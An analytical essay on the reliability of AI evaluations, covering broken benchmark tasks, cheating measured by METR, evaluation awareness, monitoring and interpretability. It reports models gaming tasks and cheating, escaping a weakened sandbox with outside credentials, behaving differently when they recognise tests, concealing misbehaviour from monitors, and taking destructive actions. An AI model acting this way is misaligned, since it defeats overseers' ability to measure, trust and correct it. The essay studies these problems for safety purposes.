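Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models, can be unreliable even for coding, which ought to be one of the easier skills to test. In a typical coding benchmark, the model changes a program and hidden tests check whether the change works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, to SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or answers had entered models' training data. OpenAI later retracted the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

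OpenAI examined the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter picked out 286 that might be faulty. AI agents then investigated each of these by running the tests and studying models' failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Some hidden tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected solutions that worked. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions.

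Frontier models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and we can work out how much of that rise the faults could explain. If a model's score is *s* and a share *b* of the tasks are broken, then

lowest possible score on sound tasks = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

highest possible score on sound tasks = *s* / (1 − *b*)

The first applies if the model passed every broken task, and the second if it failed them all. We also have to keep the results between 0% and 100%. With *b* at 30%, the earlier score corresponds to between 0% and 33% of the sound tasks, and the later one to between 72% and 100%. So the models did get much better at these tasks, although some of the sound tasks may have been in their training data. But the faults make it very hard to compare good models. Two models could both score 80.3% even if one solved 72% of the sound tasks and the other solved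 them all.

The engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had picked out, so there may be more faults among the other 445.

Interpretability would not have helped here, because the models were not at fault and people found the problem by reading instructions and running tests. OpenAI notes that such faults are easier to find now that models can help inspect each task. Anthropic made a smaller correction to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document it published about the model's tests and risks. A better check found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

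### Cheating

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

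METR (2026) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or does something the task doesn't allow. The result depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| How the cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
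|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

A model's measured time horizon can depend on how cheating is scored. In a simplified example, a model solves three of ten long tasks properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if those attempts are excluded. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the scoring rule determines whether the model's horizon is shorter or longer than these tasks. METR also found that excluding cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the most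 informative long tasks.

The best way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure. Somebody worried about what the model could achieve by ignoring its instructions might learn more by counting it as success.

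METR still believed, based on other benchmark results OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. Evidence about performance was therefore good enough to rule out that level of capability, even though the headline score was useless.

### Tests that the model recognises

A test with sound questions and a sensible marking rule can still produce misleading scores if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

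Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping from it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

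We can estimate how much recognition might matter in the worst case. Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of the scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Then

escape rate when it suspects nothing = measured escape rate / (1 − *a*)

If Mythos 5.2 recognised half the scenarios, its escape rate in the others would be 6.2%. If it recognised 90%, the rate would be 31%. Recognition alone could explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% only if Mythos 5.2 recognised about 92% of the scenarios and Mythos 5 recognised none, which seems unlikely. Claude Opus 5.5 also escaped in only 3.3% of scenarios, even though it expressed suspicion less often, so most of the improvement is probably real.

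This reassurance is limited, because evaluation awareness does not always show in a model's output. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that rates of evaluation awareness were significant and that the model did not always verbalise it. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

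If a model can tell when it is being tested, even three million clean results show only how it behaves in tests, and running more tests of the same kind won't change that. This is a kind of distribution shift caused by the testing itself.

### Better tests and monitoring

People who think testing is enough can reply that all of these problems call for better tests. OpenAI wants experienced developers to build benchmarks specifically for testing models, instead of adapting tasks from old software projects. Before releasing Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks, scenarios modelled on real incidents, and impossible tasks to its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The impossible tasks help detect cheating, since a model that appears to complete one must have done something wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that its testing still has limits.

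The hospital can also monitor the model in use. Doctors might check one in every 50 summaries, chosen at random, against the full record. The sample would come from real work, which is what the hospital cares about. The model also couldn't detect that it was being tested, as long as its input didn't show which summaries the doctors would check.

OpenAI's monitoring somewhat reassured METR. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI had caught incidents while monitoring its internal use of the model and shared them with METR. OpenAI had also avoided training against the model's chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before answering, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. METR reasoned that if OpenAI was catching these faults, it would probably catch more dangerous ones too.

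METR then added a warning that is awkward for anyone who relies on scores. If future models show much less bad behaviour, it might become *more* concerned, because they may have learned to avoid detection. To see why, suppose we start by thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously unsafe, and that monitoring never raises a false alarm. These numbers are invented. The monitoring finds nothing. If it would have caught an unsafe model 90% of the time, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to

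(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1%

If it would have caught one only 20% of the time, the chance is still

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8%

A model's record can be clean because the model behaved well or because the monitoring missed misbehaviour that it concealed. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how well the monitoring detects concealed behaviour, which can't be judged from the record itself. A company can estimate this by planting misbehaviour and checking whether its monitors catch it. METR says that outsiders can't check such things in an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to internal systems. METR seems to mean the company's own systems and records, so interpretability isn't the only remedy, as the company could also give outsiders that access.

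Outsiders have other reasons for caution. OpenAI had the right to review METR's findings before publication, and METR itself warned the public not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. A good result on a test of one property is also weak evidence about another. METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to test the model's capabilities. It stated that its summary did not try to assess alignment, so a hospital would need other evidence to judge whether Opus 5.5 would be honest about its mistakes.

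Monitoring also detects a problem only after it has happened. That may be tolerable when a summary leaves out details, but not when a mistake is irreversible. Still, observed behaviour has changed companies' minds. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

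### What looking inside has added

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how the network uses them. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives an example. When a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an internal pattern for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers call such patterns features. They are hard to find because a model packs many concepts into the same neurons. Amodei reported that Anthropic had identified more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the company had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

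To test whether these methods could find real problems, Anthropic had one team deliberately give a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task. Other teams then tried to find the fault. According to Amodei, several succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively.

This result is more encouraging than the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, whose explanation methods could not conclusively reveal unknown shortcuts in image classifiers. But it doesn't show that the teams needed to examine the model's internals. If only some of the successful teams benefited much from the tools, others presumably managed without them. A team might find a planted fault by searching the training data or questioning the model, without understanding its internals. To measure how much examining the internals helped, we would give every team the same access to the training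 data and the same opportunity to question the model, but let only some of them examine the internals.

A newer result comes closer to that. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that translates a model's internal state into ordinary language. A language model represents its current state as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The tool has two parts, which both start as copies of the model. One turns the activation into a passage of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone:

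activation *h* → text → rebuilt activation *ĥ*

Training rewards the two parts for making *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. If the text left out most of the information in the activation, the second part could not rebuild it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this tool to AI agents doing a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model. They did better than agents with other methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data. So in this experiment, evidence from inside the model could replace evidence about its training. But researchers had again planted the fault, and faults that develop by accident may be harder to recognise.

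The text may also mislead people. Training does not explicitly reward the tool for faithful or understandable explanations, and because its two parts are trained together, they could learn to do their task while using words in ways that a human reader would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques, which partly addresses Durán and Jongsma's worry about who checks the explanation.

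Anthropic used an interpretability tool in early 2026 while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't say so. Anyone who read only the model's outputs would have missed these cases.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes experiments that look for such a change more directly. The company inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, then ran behavioural tests, including tests of deception and of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In an invented example, a model deceives users in 2% of ordinary test conversations and in 9% when engineers suppress these representations. The hospital would be unwise to rely on the 2%. But suppressing part of a model's internal state might make it work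 badly, so the engineers should also suppress unrelated patterns to the same degree. If deception rose to 9% then too, they would have learned nothing about evaluation awareness.

In these experiments, the engineers use interpretability to get a more relevant test score, and the final evidence is still a count of what the model does.

Internal evidence can also help explain behaviour that tests have already found. Tests of Mythos 5 showed that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it was taking them. This affects how to fix the problem, because clearer rules might help a model that had misunderstood what it was allowed to do, but would probably help less if the model already represented its action as forbidden.

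### Amodei and Nanda on detecting deception

Amodei thinks behaviour is an especially poor guide to deception, because a deceptive model may behave well in order to deceive. He compares testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. You may learn something from the answers, but you wouldn't want to depend on them. He hopes interpretability will become an "MRI for AI", a scan that is highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025, he said he would bet strongly on reaching this point within five to ten years, and that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

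Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to agree. But in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, through interpretability or any other method. He accepts that a deceptive model could say whatever people want to hear, and that faking its internal processes seems much harder. But he objects that people who make this argument judge behavioural tests more strictly than interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors too, and concepts overlap in the same neurons.

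Nanda also points out that it is hard to prove a model isn't deceptive. Researchers who look for deception inside it and find none may have missed it, and it isn't clear whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to be sure. In the comments on his post, one reader suggested running only the part of the model that people understood. Another replied that no explanation they knew of accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain.

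Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the title of Nanda's post suggests. Nanda wrote it to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception, then added a note admitting that Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly say so. Amodei expects scans to work alongside other techniques. Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth investing in as one of several imperfect defences, because it may catch what other methods miss.

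An invented example shows what such a defence can and can't do. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an interpretability check misses 40%. If their failures are unrelated, both miss only

10% × 40% = 4%

so a rather poor check has more than halved the number that get through. But Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The hospital, or more likely a government, would need about five such checks on top of the tests to get there, all with unrelated failures. If the models that fool the tests also fool the interpretability checks, the extra checks add nothing.

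A reader of Nanda's post made a good argument for still looking inside models. Companies train their products heavily to sound friendly, while researchers put less effort into the personas of their experimental models. Questioning a model may therefore work better in research than with a commercial model, whose internal state could reveal more than its answers.

Nanda has since continued in the same direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now prefers problems on which it can measure progress with practical tasks. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness as an example, because a simple way of adjusting a model's internal state had worked better than more complex methods. He also told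 the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes".

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations, using learned weights, and converts it to a probability, such as the probability that the model is being deceptive. Engineers train the probe on labelled examples and measure its accuracy on held-out ones. They need access to the model's internals but don't need to understand them. If they trust the probe, they trust it because it has done well on a test. This basis for trust is much closer to Lipton's position than to the idea that people must understand a model before they can trust it, and it raises his question of whether the test examples resemble the real ones. Researchers can easily label examples from a model they have instructed to lie, but they have few confirmed examples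 of a model deceiving people without being told to.

Neither of Amodei's deadlines has passed. In November 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, drawing on interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. For now, Anthropic, the company most committed to interpretability, uses it much as Nanda recommends.

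### How much of the second premise survives

Broken questions and cheating don't refute the claim that test results can predict good performance. OpenAI found the broken questions by examining the test, and METR detected the cheating by examining what the model did. Both cases give good reason to distrust a published score until someone has checked how the testers got it, but nobody had to understand the model to find either problem.

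Evaluation awareness is more serious, because it can spoil an otherwise sound test. Even so, because a model is in effect deterministic, it can treat tests differently only if something about them is different. The premise therefore holds if the tests are like real use in every way that affects the model's behaviour. For the X-ray model, engineers could largely meet this condition by drawing test images at random from the hospital's own patients. With a language model, they have to find out whether it can tell the tests apart from real work, and they can't learn that from a score. Experiments that suppress a model's awareness of tests can partly show this, so interpretability is useful even to people who only want to know how well a model will perform.

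How much this matters depends on what the hospital wants to trust the model to do. If it wants accurate summaries, it can compare a random sample of real ones with the patients' records, and it has little need to look inside the model. If it wants assurance that the model would never deceive staff when the stakes were high, it has few or no real cases to sample, and the model may recognise invented ones as tests. Lipton's premise is weakest here, but interpretability can't yet provide that assurance either. Until something can, the hospital would do better to limit what the model can do without a person's approval.
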